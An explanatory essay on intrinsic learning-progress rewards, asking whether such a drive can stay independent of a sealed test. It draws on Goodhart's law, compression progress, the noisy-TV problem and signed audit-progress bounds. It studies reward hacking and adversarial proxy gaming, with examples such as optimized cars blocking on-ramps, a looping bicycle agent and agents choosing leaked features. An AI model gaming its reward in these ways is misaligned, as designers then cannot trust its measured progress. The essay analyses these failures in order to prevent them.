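# Can a learner's own progress signal stay independent of the objective it is tested on?

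## What the question asks

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number, called the reward, and training makes the actions that brought high rewards more likely. Designers usually tie the reward to a task, such as winning a game. In work on intrinsic motivation, which goes back to the early 1990s, the agent computes a reward from its own condition, so that it has something to pursue when it isn't receiving any task reward. Some of these rewards are for learning itself. The agent tracks how well it predicts or performs, and its reward is how much it has recently improved.

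Researchers call this quantity learning progress, and the usual recipe for it is short. As *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) describes it, the agent tracks its performance on each task over time, estimates the rate of change, and practises the tasks where that rate is largest. A sharp fall can count as well as a sharp rise, since a skill that is slipping may be worth another visit. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) puts the idea as a subtraction:

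LP(m, π_i, n) = P(m; π_{i+n}) − P(m; π_i)

Here π_i is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) after i decisions about what to train on, and P(m; π_i) is its performance on task m. The formula does not specify what P measures, so two very different rewards both count as learning progress. P can be the agent's score on exercises it set itself, in which case the reward comes entirely from inside the agent, or its score on the test the designers will use to judge it, in which case the reward is that test in another form.

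Designers usually want an agent to learn so that it can do something useful, such as diagnose patients or write working software. They measure this with a test the agent does not train on, because a test that has shaped the training is poor evidence of how the agent will do on anything else. If the agent rewards itself for learning, they therefore need to find out whether that reward stays independent of the test and whether the agent does well on the test anyway.

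### Loss, stream and target

Most of the notation comes from Mittal and Gupta (2026), *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*. θ_t is the agent's learning state at step t. They use θ for the state of a model, but here it covers everything the agent holds as a learner, including its memory, past data, prediction errors and confidence. The drive, r_t, is the internal reward that the agent computes from this state.

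A loss ℓ(θ, z) is a number for how badly an agent in state θ does on an item z, so lower is better. Where the item is a question x with a right answer y, a common choice is log-loss:

ℓ(θ, (x, y)) = −log p_θ(y | x)

The term p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the agent gave to the right answer. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 when this probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. An agent can also reduce its loss by making its confidence more accurate, without changing any answers.

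The target is what the designers want, as measured by the protected test. E(θ), the true loss on the target, is the average of ℓ(θ, z) over all the items that a fixed distribution Q could produce. Nobody can usually compute that average exactly, so designers take a finite panel of items z_1, …, z_n and compute

Ê_n(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ, z_i)

A held-out test is a panel whose items stay out of training. As long as they do, Ê_n(θ) differs from E(θ) only by sampling error. Once the panel has influenced θ, Ê_n can fall while E stays the same. A sealed audit is stricter, since the agent cannot choose, alter or inspect the test distribution except through a permitted release of results.

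The agent's stream is the data it sees in training. The agent may partly choose its stream, and it need not resemble Q.

Mittal and Gupta warn that progress on an audit does not certify that the audit covers everything a deployer cares about. Even a perfect value of E(θ) would not remove this limitation. It applies to every test and every kind of reward, so it is a separate problem from the one discussed here.

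### How the target gets into the drive

A student has six weeks to study ten subjects before a sealed exam. Every Sunday she answers ten practice questions in each subject, compares her marks with last Sunday's, and spends the week on the subject where her marks rose most. Her weekly gain is the drive, her practice material is the stream, and the exam is the target. In this form, her rule uses no information from the exam.

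If some of her practice questions come from the exam paper, her weekly gain is partly a gain on the exam, and the drive's formula takes the target's data as an input. This can be called circularity by reading. It can happen without any intention to cheat, for example when a question bank happens to overlap with the exam. *LeakBench* (2026) audited agents that build clinical prediction models. Some of the available features carried information that would not exist yet at the moment of prediction, and agents picked those features when the objective rewarded them. Even a plain forward-selection procedure with no language model picked them in all ten runs under one scoring rule. These leaks affected a model's inputs rather than a drive, but the same pressure would act on any drive that scores higher for having seen the answers.

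Circularity by selection is harder to spot. Suppose a tutor gives each of fifty students a different study rule, then teaches next year's class the rule that led to the best exam result. The rule does not mention the exam, and nobody in the new class sees an exam question, but the tutor still used exam scores to choose the rule. The same thing happens in machine learning whenever designers use target scores to decide which drive, setting, checkpoint or update to keep.

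Some researchers think a reward should be chosen for how well it serves the objective. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish the reward an agent pursues from the fitness by which someone judges the agent, much as hunger differs from reproductive success. They define the best reward as the one that yields the highest fitness. A reward chosen this way carries information about fitness even if it contains no term for fitness.

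A progress signal can be independent of the test objective in what the learner optimizes, but not in how its designers tuned it. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), the policy that explores optimizes only intrinsic reward, while separate components learn the downstream tasks. But each drive in the study also has its own scaling factors and normalization, and only a record of the project, not the formulas, could show how the designers chose those numbers.

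Finally, the student's work may change the exam. If the examiners set questions on whatever the candidates have been reading, her enthusiasm for one subject will shift the exam towards it. This is circularity by influence, in which pursuing the drive changes the test or what it measures. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) simulate a simple case in which a recommender's suggestions alter the preferences of the user it is meant to serve. They argue that tests on fixed datasets cannot detect this, because the dataset does not change with the user's preferences.

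No standard word covers all three. Papers use "leakage" for any flow of information about a protected test into training, selection or design, and "endogenous signals" for signals that come from within the agent.

### Why a clean drive can still mislead

If the student's rule is free of all three kinds of circularity, her weekly gain is a proxy: it stands in for the exam result because the two tend to move together. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Most people know his law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

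Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it, and a progress signal is open to each.

- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect proxy also chooses its noise, so a student who picks the largest of ten weekly gains will often pick the subject with the luckiest questions.
- Extremal: hard selection pushes into territory where the old relationship no longer holds, as when the hunt for ever larger gains leads the student to card tricks, which she can learn in an evening and which no examiner will ask about.
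- Causal: someone acts on the proxy directly and cuts its link to the goal, as when a teacher hands out the answers to the practice questions and every weekly gain jumps.
- Adversarial: an agent with goals of its own works the proxy, as when a student whose parents pay her for each week's gain fails the first quiz on purpose.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) rates the regressional kind as the easiest to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can discount a noisy measure, and the extremal kind as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) excludes adversarial effects from its results on the grounds that its models were too weak to manipulate a proxy, and cautions that its curves might not hold for stronger models. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial kind requires only an agent whose goal differs from the regulator's.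 A self-rewarding learner meets that description by construction, because it pursues r_t while its designers want a low E(θ).

The damage from maximizing a proxy depends on how its errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as M = G + ξ, the goal plus a discrepancy. In their weak version of Goodhart's law, pushing M further becomes useless for the goal, and in the strong version it becomes harmful. As selection narrows to the options with the highest M, the correlation between M and G fades extremely slowly if the discrepancies are normally distributed, but it can turn negative if they have thick tails, which make huge errors more likely. Their rule of thumb for thick tails is that, with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting anything narrower than the top 49% of options may be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995.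 So even if a drive tracks test scores during ordinary training, it may not be safe to maximize.

The collapse is not inevitable either. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated small artificial environments with random pairs of true and proxy rewards. They optimized the proxy with increasing strength and checked whether the true reward rose and then fell. They found this pattern in 19.3% of experiments.

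### Reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the failure its first formal definition. Let J_1(π) and J_2(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under two reward functions R_1 and R_2. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′)

A pair of rewards is hackable if some change of behaviour raises one and lowers the other. The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. If it earns equal reward for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable,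 even though the proxy still leaves out the kitchen.

That second case depends on the robot having a short list of possible policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set includes all policies, including those that act at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one reward is constant or both rank all policies identically. Their proof covers finite environments and rewards that depend on the current state and action. A progress reward depends on what the agent knew a moment ago, so the theorem applies only if the environment's state includes the learning state and remains finite. The definition of hackability still applies, with the drive as one reward and the target as the other.

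Nearly every drive is hackable by this standard, so it is little help in telling good drives from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a more practical definition. They start from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving under which the proxy and the true reward correlate, and define hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that makes the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In their traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. The optimized cars block the on-ramps, which keeps the highway moving but leaves everyone else stuck, and the true reward drops from about −2,280 to −57,380. For the student, the equivalent test, which a designer can run, is whether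 she does worse in the exam than she would have with her old timetable.

### Independence and usefulness

Whether a drive depends on the target is a question about where its information came from, which is separate from whether pursuing the drive improves the target. A drive that uses no information from the target may fail to improve it, and a drive that improves the target may have used such information. The two questions are easy to confuse because "uncontaminated" sounds like praise.

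Mittal and Gupta construct a drive that is fully independent of the audit but worthless. Their learner has two adjustable quantities. Its stream loss depends only on the first, and its audit loss depends only on the second. A policy that improves the first while letting the second decay earns positive progress at every step, but its audit loss never improves. Similarly, a student who gets better at chess every week while forgetting her chemistry would not improve on a chemistry exam.

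The reverse case is a drive that rewards the agent for each fall in E(θ) and penalizes each rise at the same rate. This drive is completely circular because it is computed from the target at every step, but the agent's total reward cannot keep growing once E(θ) stops falling. Dependence does not guarantee usefulness, since a student who rewards herself for marks on a leaked chemistry exam can memorize the answers without learning any chemistry.

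The same drive can also be useful from one starting point and harmful from another. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a world with two goods, x and y, where true value is x + y and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. An optimizer that maximizes only x ends at roughly x = 4.25 and y = 0. True value falls from 6 to 4.25 if it starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). Similarly, a weak student may benefit from almost any study rule, including one that would set a strong student back.

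An experiment with human learners comes close to the running example. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) had 382 people spend 250 trials on four families of cartoon monsters, guessing which food each monster liked. Three families followed a rule, and the fourth was random, so nobody could learn it. The researchers told one group to learn about all four families for a test at the end, and told the other to choose freely. They then fitted each person's choices with a model that weighed recent accuracy against recent progress, defined as the change in accuracy within the last 15 trials on a family. Of the people whose choices followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who chose families where their accuracy was low.

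This is decent evidence that a signal from the learner's own record can serve a target that the signal doesn't use, with two reservations. Ten and colleagues sorted people by strategy after the fact, so those who followed their progress may have been better learners to begin with. Mastery was also measured on the same families that people had been practising, so the practice and the target were nearly the same, which is the easiest case for any internal drive. The group that expected the test spent 37% of its trials on the random family, against 23% in the other group, but still finished with somewhat higher scores.

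Independence and usefulness also conflict, because the direct way to learn whether an independent drive helps is to check results on the target. Checking once at the end of a project does no harm if no decision depends on the result. But if designers keep the drive when the result is good and try another when it is bad, they introduce circularity by selection, because they are choosing the drive by its target scores.

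## The view that a drive built only from learning is enough

Designers can avoid choosing a drive by how well it scores on the target if they choose it in advance, for reasons that do not depend on any particular target. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber makes the fullest case for such a drive in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). He argues that an agent that keeps getting better at explaining what it has seen will be better prepared for whatever tasks it meets later, so designers do not need to include those tasks in its curiosity reward.

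### Compression progress

A compressor is a program that uses patterns in data to store it in fewer bits. Prediction and compression are closely related, because a program that can predict most of the data has to store only the exceptions. Schmidhuber's example is Newton's law of gravity, a short formula that lets an observer record the motion of any number of falling apples in far fewer bits.

His agent stores its whole history, h, and runs a compressor, p, that keeps looking for a shorter way to encode it. C(p, h) is the cost of encoding the history, which in the simplest version is the length in bits of a program that reproduces it. The drive is the number of bits the agent has just saved:

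r_int(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

Here p(t) is the old compressor, p(t+1) is the new one, and h(≤t+1) is everything the agent has observed and done so far. Schmidhuber insists that both terms use the same history. Suppose the agent needed 1,000 bits to store its history yesterday. With today's observations added, the old compressor needs 1,100 bits and the new one 1,020, so learning saved 80 bits. Subtracting today's 1,020 from yesterday's 1,000 would give −20, which would penalize the agent for having seen more of the world. Using bits per observation wouldn't fix this, because the agent could then improve its average by sitting in a dark room, where each new observation takes almost no bits to store.

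Counting the program's length also removes the benefit of rote learning. If the agent memorizes a page of random digits, the digits become part of the program, so memorizing them saves no space.

Schmidhuber argues that curiosity is useful because short explanations of the past usually reflect regularities that continue into the future, which an agent can use to plan. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could find out for itself whether curiosity is worthwhile. But real agents have limited computing power and may go a long time without any task reward, so he thinks designers should build curiosity in from the start. This is a reason to choose a drive that doesn't use target scores.

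This view rests on his explicit assumption that in realistic worlds a better explanation of the past "can only help" an agent to predict the future and to solve tasks sooner. His earlier paper, *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), claimed only that knowing regularities "may improve" an agent's planning. The weaker claim is easier to defend because curiosity can also do harm. If an agent with limited time to find an exit spends an hour studying the pattern in the wallpaper, it has an hour less to search, even if it now explains its past better.

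The drive is also not automatically independent of the target. In Schmidhuber's formulation, the agent's history includes every external reward it receives, so if designers deliver a target score as a reward, that score becomes part of the data the agent compresses. To prevent this kind of circularity, designers have to keep the test out of everything the agent observes.

### Progress on comparable situations

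Re-encoding an entire history after every learning step takes a lot of computation, and Schmidhuber lists a less demanding measure of progress as future work. Roboticists usually track prediction errors instead. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan begin with a version they call nonsense, which rewards a robot according to how much its average error has fallen since a little earlier. If the robot has been trying to predict how a leaf moves in the wind and then turns to face a white wall, its error drops sharply and its reward rises, even though it has learned nothing.

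Schmidhuber's solution, from 1991, was to test the predictor twice on the same situation:

r(t) = E(t) − E′(t)

E(t) is the error before the predictor learns from the situation, and E′(t) is the error afterwards. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, object that comparing the two works only for slow learners. A predictor that memorizes each example would cut E′(t) to zero after seeing it once, even for the leaf. One example is also a small sample, so chance can easily hide any real progress.

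Their robot sorts its experience into regions of similar situations and measures progress within each one:

r(t) = ⟨E_R(t − k)⟩ − ⟨E_R(t)⟩

The angle brackets are averages over recent predictions in region R, and k is the gap between the two averages. The leaf and the wall fall into different regions, so switching between them earns no reward. The robot creates the regions itself by splitting a region in two when it contains too many examples. Oudeyer and Kaplan apply the same subtraction to skills. An agent sets itself a goal, measures how far it falls short, and earns reward as the shortfall shrinks.

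Oudeyer and colleagues tried the regional version on a simulated robot that shared a room with a toy and had to predict how far away the toy was. One range of the robot's sounds made the toy move at random, another made it jump to the robot, and a third made it stand still, in which case the distance depended on how the robot drove its wheels. After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on the jumping toy, which was easy to predict, and later moved on to the stationary one. It mostly avoided the sounds that made the toy unpredictable.

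Every 100 actions, the researchers froze the predictor and tested it on examples of the stationary toy from a separate run, which the drive did not use. Over 100 repetitions, the curious robot learned about the stationary toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random, and it ended with a lower error. In a typical run, the random robot was ahead for the first 3,000 actions because the curious one was still exploring the jumping toy. The experiment supports the view, but under easy conditions. The room offered only two things to learn, and the test covered one of them, so a robot that kept looking for progress was likely to reach it.

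An agent can also make progress before its results improve. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues give the example of someone trying to open a combination lock. Each failure rules out a combination, but the success rate stays at zero until the lock opens. They had 175 people play alchemists who chose which potion to attempt and guessed its recipe. A model based on the share of possible recipes still untried explained their choices better than one based on changes in their results. An artificial agent could use a signal like this before its first success if it knew how many possibilities there were. However, the study provides no evidence on whether choosing goals this way makes people learn more.

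### The noisy TV

Early curiosity rewards, including one that Schmidhuber published in 1990, were proportional to prediction error. The idea was that a large error marks something the agent has yet to learn. Television static is a counterexample, because watching it never makes the next frame easier to predict. An agent rewarded for prediction error may therefore watch it forever, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem.

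Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, describe two forms of it. The television may already be on, or the agent may hold the remote control and produce static whenever it presses a button. They write the next observation as

o′ = g(s′, a) + ε

where g(s′, a) is the part that follows from the agent's action a and the new state s′, and ε is random noise. More experience reduces the agent's uncertainty about g but does nothing about ε. Mittal and Gupta measured the attraction in an experiment where 8 of 32 families of puzzles were pure noise. An agent whose reward was prediction error spent about half of its training on those 8.

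Rewarding improvement should prevent this, because the error on static is large but does not fall. For Schmidhuber, a screen of white noise and a completely dark room are equally boring, since neither allows further compression. Mittal and Gupta prove a version of this for log-loss. If a source S has entropy H, meaning the average loss that remains even for a perfect predictor, then the total progress an agent can ever make on it has a ceiling:

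Σ [E_S(θ_{t−1}) − E_S(θ_t)] ≤ E_S(θ_0) − H

For a fair coin, H is ln 2, or about 0.69. An agent that starts 90% sure of heads has an average loss of about 1.20, so it can earn about 0.51 in total by learning that the coin is fair, and nothing after that. An agent whose reward is its loss would keep earning about 0.69 per toss.

The ceiling holds when reward is based on the true average loss and increases in loss count as negative reward. A real agent estimates its loss from a limited number of tosses, so a lucky streak can look like progress. Lucky and unlucky streaks cancel out only if both count toward the reward. If unlucky streaks are ignored, the agent can easily collect reward without learning anything.

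### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues built Learning Progress Monitoring, a drive based on this principle, for agents that observe the world through images. It uses two neural networks. The first predicts the next observation from the current observation and the agent's action. The second estimates the error the first would have made before its latest update.

At each step the agent acts, sees what happens, and computes the logarithm of the first network's squared error, ε_t. It then asks the second network for the error that the previous version would have been expected to make in the same situation, g(o_t, a_t). The reward is the difference:

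r_t = g(o_t, a_t) − ε_t

Both networks update at regular intervals, and the second trains on a short queue of recent errors. Because the errors are logarithms, the reward measures proportional improvement, and halving the squared error gives a reward of about 0.69 whatever its starting size. When the agent looks at static, the second network correctly predicts that the first will make a large error, so the reward is close to zero on average. Memorizing examples doesn't raise the reward either, because the agent computes the error on each new observation before training on it.

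Hou and colleagues also relate the reward to information gain (IG), which measures how much the data have changed the agent's beliefs about the right model. They prove that the reward is at least IG/c, where c is a positive constant, and that under a further condition the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is. The proof assumes a simple form of random noise and applies to an idealized version of the reward. The inequality is weaker than their description of the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain. It rules out a small reward when the agent has learned a lot, but does not rule out a large reward when the agent has learned only a little, which is the more worrying case for an agent trying to maximize the reward.

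In the experiments, the drive coped well with noise:

- **Handwritten digits.** One image always led to the same next image, and another led to a random one. The reward for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. A rival method that explicitly estimates noise took about 400 steps and favoured the random images for a while.
- **A 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit.** With a wall of flickering pixels in the middle room, agents using the drive visited 1,434 places on average, the most of any method. Without noise, a rival method that rewards novelty was slightly ahead.
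- **A car in a valley.** The drive led to 76.5% coverage of the possible states without noise, which put it fifth of seven methods. With noise it came first, at 67.0% against 61.0% for the runner-up, but there were only five runs and the results varied widely. One rival fell from 90.9% to 12.8%.
- **Atari games.** The drive produced the best score in four of six comparisons. Adding noise reduced its score in Space Invaders by 3.9%, while the strongest method on the clean version of the game lost its entire score.

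This is good evidence that rewarding improvement protects an agent from static, but weaker evidence that a drive built only from learning is enough. In the Atari games, the agent's reward was the game score plus the drive, so it was also training on the target. In the maze, the drive was the only reward, but the only task was to see more of the maze.

### Objectives that come from the agent

The drives above reward an agent for learning about its world. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) extends this idea to how an agent chooses its goals. An ordinary objective is exogenous, meaning its definition does not refer to the agent, so it applies to any agent in the same way. A subjective function is endogenous, meaning it depends on the agent's own features, such as its current expectations. A language model rewarded for its own confidence also has an endogenous objective.

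Gershman's main example is expected prediction error. For a goal g and a starting situation s, it reduces to

U_g(s) = V_g(s) − V̂_g(s)

V_g(s) is the average reward the agent would actually get by pursuing the goal, with a discount for delay, and V̂_g(s) is the agent's current estimate of it. Suppose the agent estimates that it has a 20% chance of getting through a maze when its real chance is 70%. Ignoring the discount, the goal is worth the difference, 0.5. As the agent learns the maze, its estimate rises towards 0.7 and the goal's worth falls towards zero. Goals that are hopeless or already mastered are worth nothing, so the agent keeps moving to goals that it can reach but does not yet expect to. The agent can't observe V_g(s) directly, so it has to learn from experience which goals tend to turn out better than it expects.

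Gershman argues that if an agent that sets its own rewards decided that everything was rewarding, its expectations would rise to match, leaving no surprise to enjoy. The agent could try to keep its expectations low by learning slowly, but he argues that this would reduce the reward it actually obtains. These arguments suggest that the objective resists self-deception, but they don't prove it, and Gershman says the framework is not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm.

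He also points out that systems that learn their own loss functions usually tie them to an outside measure of task performance, because otherwise they could make the loss meaningless, for example by giving every output the maximum reward. But this safeguard creates the dependence that a purely internal drive is supposed to avoid. If the outside measure is the target, the result is circularity by selection.

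An objective can also come from inside an agent and still be about something outside it. Oudeyer and Kaplan give the example of a child who does his homework because he thinks it will get him his dream job. His motivation is internal but not intrinsic, since he is working for a separate result. They reserve "intrinsic" for rewards that depend on comparing pieces of information, regardless of what the information means. This definition excludes a reward for finding food but includes a reward for finding anything surprising. A drive that meets the definition cannot single out the target, which is the best argument for its independence. It also means the drive does not direct the agent towards the parts of the world that the designers care about.

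### What an untouched test can establish

Independence has a statistical benefit. Suppose designers choose a drive in advance, train an agent with it, and stop at a point they chose without looking at the test. They then score the final agent, θ_T, once on a panel of n items drawn independently from the target distribution Q. Neither the items nor any results from them have influenced the agent, and the agent has not changed Q.

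Each item's loss is then an independent draw whose average value is the true loss, E(θ_T). The panel score Ê_n(θ_T) is the mean of n such draws, so it is an unbiased estimate, too high or too low only by the luck of which items the designers drew. If every loss lies between 0 and R, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance of a large error:

P(|Ê_n(θ_T) − E(θ_T)| ≥ e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²/R²)

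Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of error that the designers will accept, and solving for e gives

e = R √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With confidence of at least 1 − δ, the score is within e of the true loss. The formula needs a maximum loss, and log-loss has none, because it grows without limit as the probability of the right answer approaches zero. Mittal and Gupta deal with this by treating any probability below 0.01 as 0.01, which caps the loss at about 4.6. They use panels of 512 items, and for δ = 0.05 the calculation is

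e = 4.6 × √(3.69 / 1,024) ≈ 0.28

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so the designers would need 2,048 items to halve it to 0.14 and about 3,900 to reduce it to 0.1. The formula does not include the agent's size, the length of its training or its drive, so the bound holds even if the agent spent a million steps collecting reward for nothing useful.

The score can therefore be trustworthy but poor. On questions with ten possible answers, an agent that gives every answer the same probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. If an agent scores 2.30 after long training on its own progress, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.02 to 2.58 for its true loss, the designers have good evidence that it is doing little better than guessing.

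## The view that progress must be scored on a sealed test

An untouched test can show designers that their agent has learned nothing they wanted, but only after training is over. Mittal and Gupta try to avoid that outcome by rewarding the agent for the fall in its loss on a sealed audit, rather than on its own data stream. They present this as the condition under which Schmidhuber's compression progress becomes a credible sign of improvement.

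### Signed audit progress

The reward at step t is

r_t = E(θ_{t−1}) − E(θ_t)

where E is the true loss on the audit distribution. A fall in loss earns a positive reward, and a rise costs the agent exactly as much as an equal fall would earn. For the student, it is as if an examiner marked her on the sealed exam every Sunday, kept the questions hidden, and paid her a pound for each mark gained and charged her a pound for each mark lost.

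Suppose an agent is learning puzzles with ten possible answers. It starts by guessing, with a loss of 2.30, and then takes four steps:

| Step | Loss before | Loss after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 1.90 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 2.05 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 2.05 | 1.60 | +0.45 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.70 | −0.10 |

The rewards add up to 0.60, which is also the first loss minus the last, 2.30 − 1.70. To prove that this always happens, write out the sum:

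[E(θ_0) − E(θ_1)] + [E(θ_1) − E(θ_2)] + … + [E(θ_{T−1}) − E(θ_T)] = E(θ_0) − E(θ_T)

In this telescoping sum, every loss between the first and the last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. An agent that learns something, forgets it and learns it again therefore gets no extra reward. If only decreases in loss counted, the total reward for the four steps above would be 0.85, and the agent could keep collecting reward by repeatedly forgetting and relearning.

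The entropy ceiling that makes television static unrewarding also limits what an agent can earn on the audit. It follows from splitting the average log-loss into two parts:

E(θ) = H(Y|X) + D(θ)

H(Y|X) is the entropy of the answers once the question is known, averaged over questions. D(θ) is the average divergence between the true probabilities and the agent's, which is never negative by Gibbs' inequality. The agent's total is therefore at most E(θ_0) − H(Y|X). If every puzzle has one right answer, H(Y|X) is zero, and the lifetime total of an agent that starts at 2.30 is at most 2.30. If a fifth of the puzzles instead have answers picked at random from the ten, H(Y|X) is 0.46 and the maximum is 1.84.

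### An older version of the same sum

Reinforcement learning researchers have used this cancellation since the 1990s. Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, a practice called reward shaping, but these rewards can backfire. In a 1998 case, an agent meant to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in loops instead, because each loop collected more of the extra reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known failures of this kind to extra rewards that were not differences in a potential, a number Φ(s) assigned to each state s. When the extra reward is such a difference, a loop adds no extra reward in total, because it ends in the state where it began.

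Signed audit progress has this form, with the learning state as the state and −E as the potential. But Mittal and Gupta use it for the opposite purpose. In reward shaping, the potential is zero when the task ends, so the extra rewards add up to the same total whatever the agent does, and the choice between policies depends only on the task reward. Mittal and Gupta's agent has no separate task reward. Its final potential is −E(θ_T), so it can earn more reward only by finishing with a lower loss.

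The sum also stops telescoping if the agent discounts future rewards, as most reinforcement learning agents do. A discounting agent multiplies a reward by γ, slightly below 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a rise of 0.5 in the loss twenty steps from now reduces the agent's discounted return by only 0.06. An immediate fall of 0.1 outweighs that, so the agent would accept both, even though its loss would end up 0.4 higher.

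Designers can restore the cancellation by setting the reward to E(θ_{t−1}) − γE(θ_t) instead. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) proves this for potentials in general, and for this drive the discounted total is E(θ_0) − γ^T E(θ_T). The final loss counts for less the longer training lasts. With γ = 0.99 and 324 steps, the time limit in that paper's navigation tasks, γ^T is about 0.04, so the agent has little incentive to reduce its final loss. Mittal and Gupta's theorem is about the undiscounted sum of rewards, which a discounting agent doesn't maximize.

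The sealed test also has to stay the same throughout. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee for reward shaping is for a potential that doesn't vary with time. If an examiner switches to an easier paper mid-course, the student's marks jump and she is rewarded for progress she hasn't made. Schmidhuber compares his old and new compressors on the same history for the same reason.

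### From the true loss to a panel

In practice, the reward has to use the panel loss, Ê_n, instead of E. Mittal and Gupta's second theorem limits how far this can mislead. Let F be the set of all learning states the agent could reach, and let Δ_n be the largest gap between panel loss and true loss anywhere in F:

Δ_n = max over θ in F of |Ê_n(θ) − E(θ)|

Then the agent's total reward on the panel satisfies

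Ê_n(θ_0) − Ê_n(θ_T) ≤ E(θ_0) − E(θ_T) + 2Δ_n

The panel can overstate the first state's loss and understate the last state's loss by at most Δ_n each, so the agent can appear to have improved by up to 2Δ_n more than it has. Errors at the states in between cancel because the panel rewards telescope, just as the true rewards do. Bounding the error in each reward separately by 2Δ_n would instead give a total of 2,000Δ_n after 1,000 steps. Mittal and Gupta call their bound horizon-free because T, the number of steps, doesn't appear in it.

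The maximum over F is necessary because the panel has helped to choose the final state. If a thousand models are equally good in truth, some will look better than others on any particular panel by luck, and an agent that pursues its panel score will tend to find those. Hoeffding's inequality for a single model, which is enough for an untouched test, doesn't allow for this. The standard remedy is to multiply the chance of a large error by the number of models, N, which gives

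Δ_n = R √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

The other symbols mean the same as before. With R = 4.6, N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and n = 512,

Δ_n = 4.6 × √(10.6 / 1,024) ≈ 0.47

so 2Δ_n is about 0.94. If the puzzle-solving agent has earned 1.50 on the panel, its true loss has fallen by at least 0.56. If it has earned 0.90, it may not have improved at all. Reducing 2Δ_n to 0.1 would take about 45,000 items.

That makes the bound a coarse way to compare drives. In one of Mittal and Gupta's experiments, an agent that practised all tasks equally finished with an average loss of 1.773, against 1.728 for an agent that practised only the learnable tasks. The gap of 0.045 is about a twentieth of the 0.94 calculated above. They could detect differences this small only by repeating each experiment 20 times, which did not involve the theorem.

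They also measured how the gap between panel scores and true scores shrinks as the panel grows. They drew finite families of predictors, scored them on panels of several sizes, and compared the scores with estimates from a larger fresh sample. The largest gap fell in proportion to n^−0.527, close to the formula's n^−0.5. Quadrupling the panel therefore cut the gap to about 48% of its former size, compared with the predicted 50%. This confirms the sampling formula for finite families, but it isn't evidence about agents with far more possible states.

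### What the computer checked

Mittal and Gupta wrote the core of their argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean verified the telescoping sum, the finite-panel bound, Gibbs' inequality for a finite number of outcomes and the entropy floor. The four-line proof of the finite-panel bound applies the telescoping sum to the panel loss and the true loss, uses the definition of Δ_n at the first and last states, and finishes with an automatic procedure for linear inequalities.

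The Lean version of the bound assumes that the panel is accurate to within Δ for every state in F. Under that assumption, the total reward overstates the true improvement by at most 2Δ. Mittal and Gupta state the formula for Δ_n but didn't check it in Lean. This is a small omission because a similar result had already been checked elsewhere. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) reports that Bagnall and Stewart used another proof checker, Rocq, in 2019 to prove a general bound for finite classes from Hoeffding's inequality.

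Lean can't check the assumptions about the world, including whether the agent is unable to alter the audit and whether F contains every state the agent could reach.

### Large models

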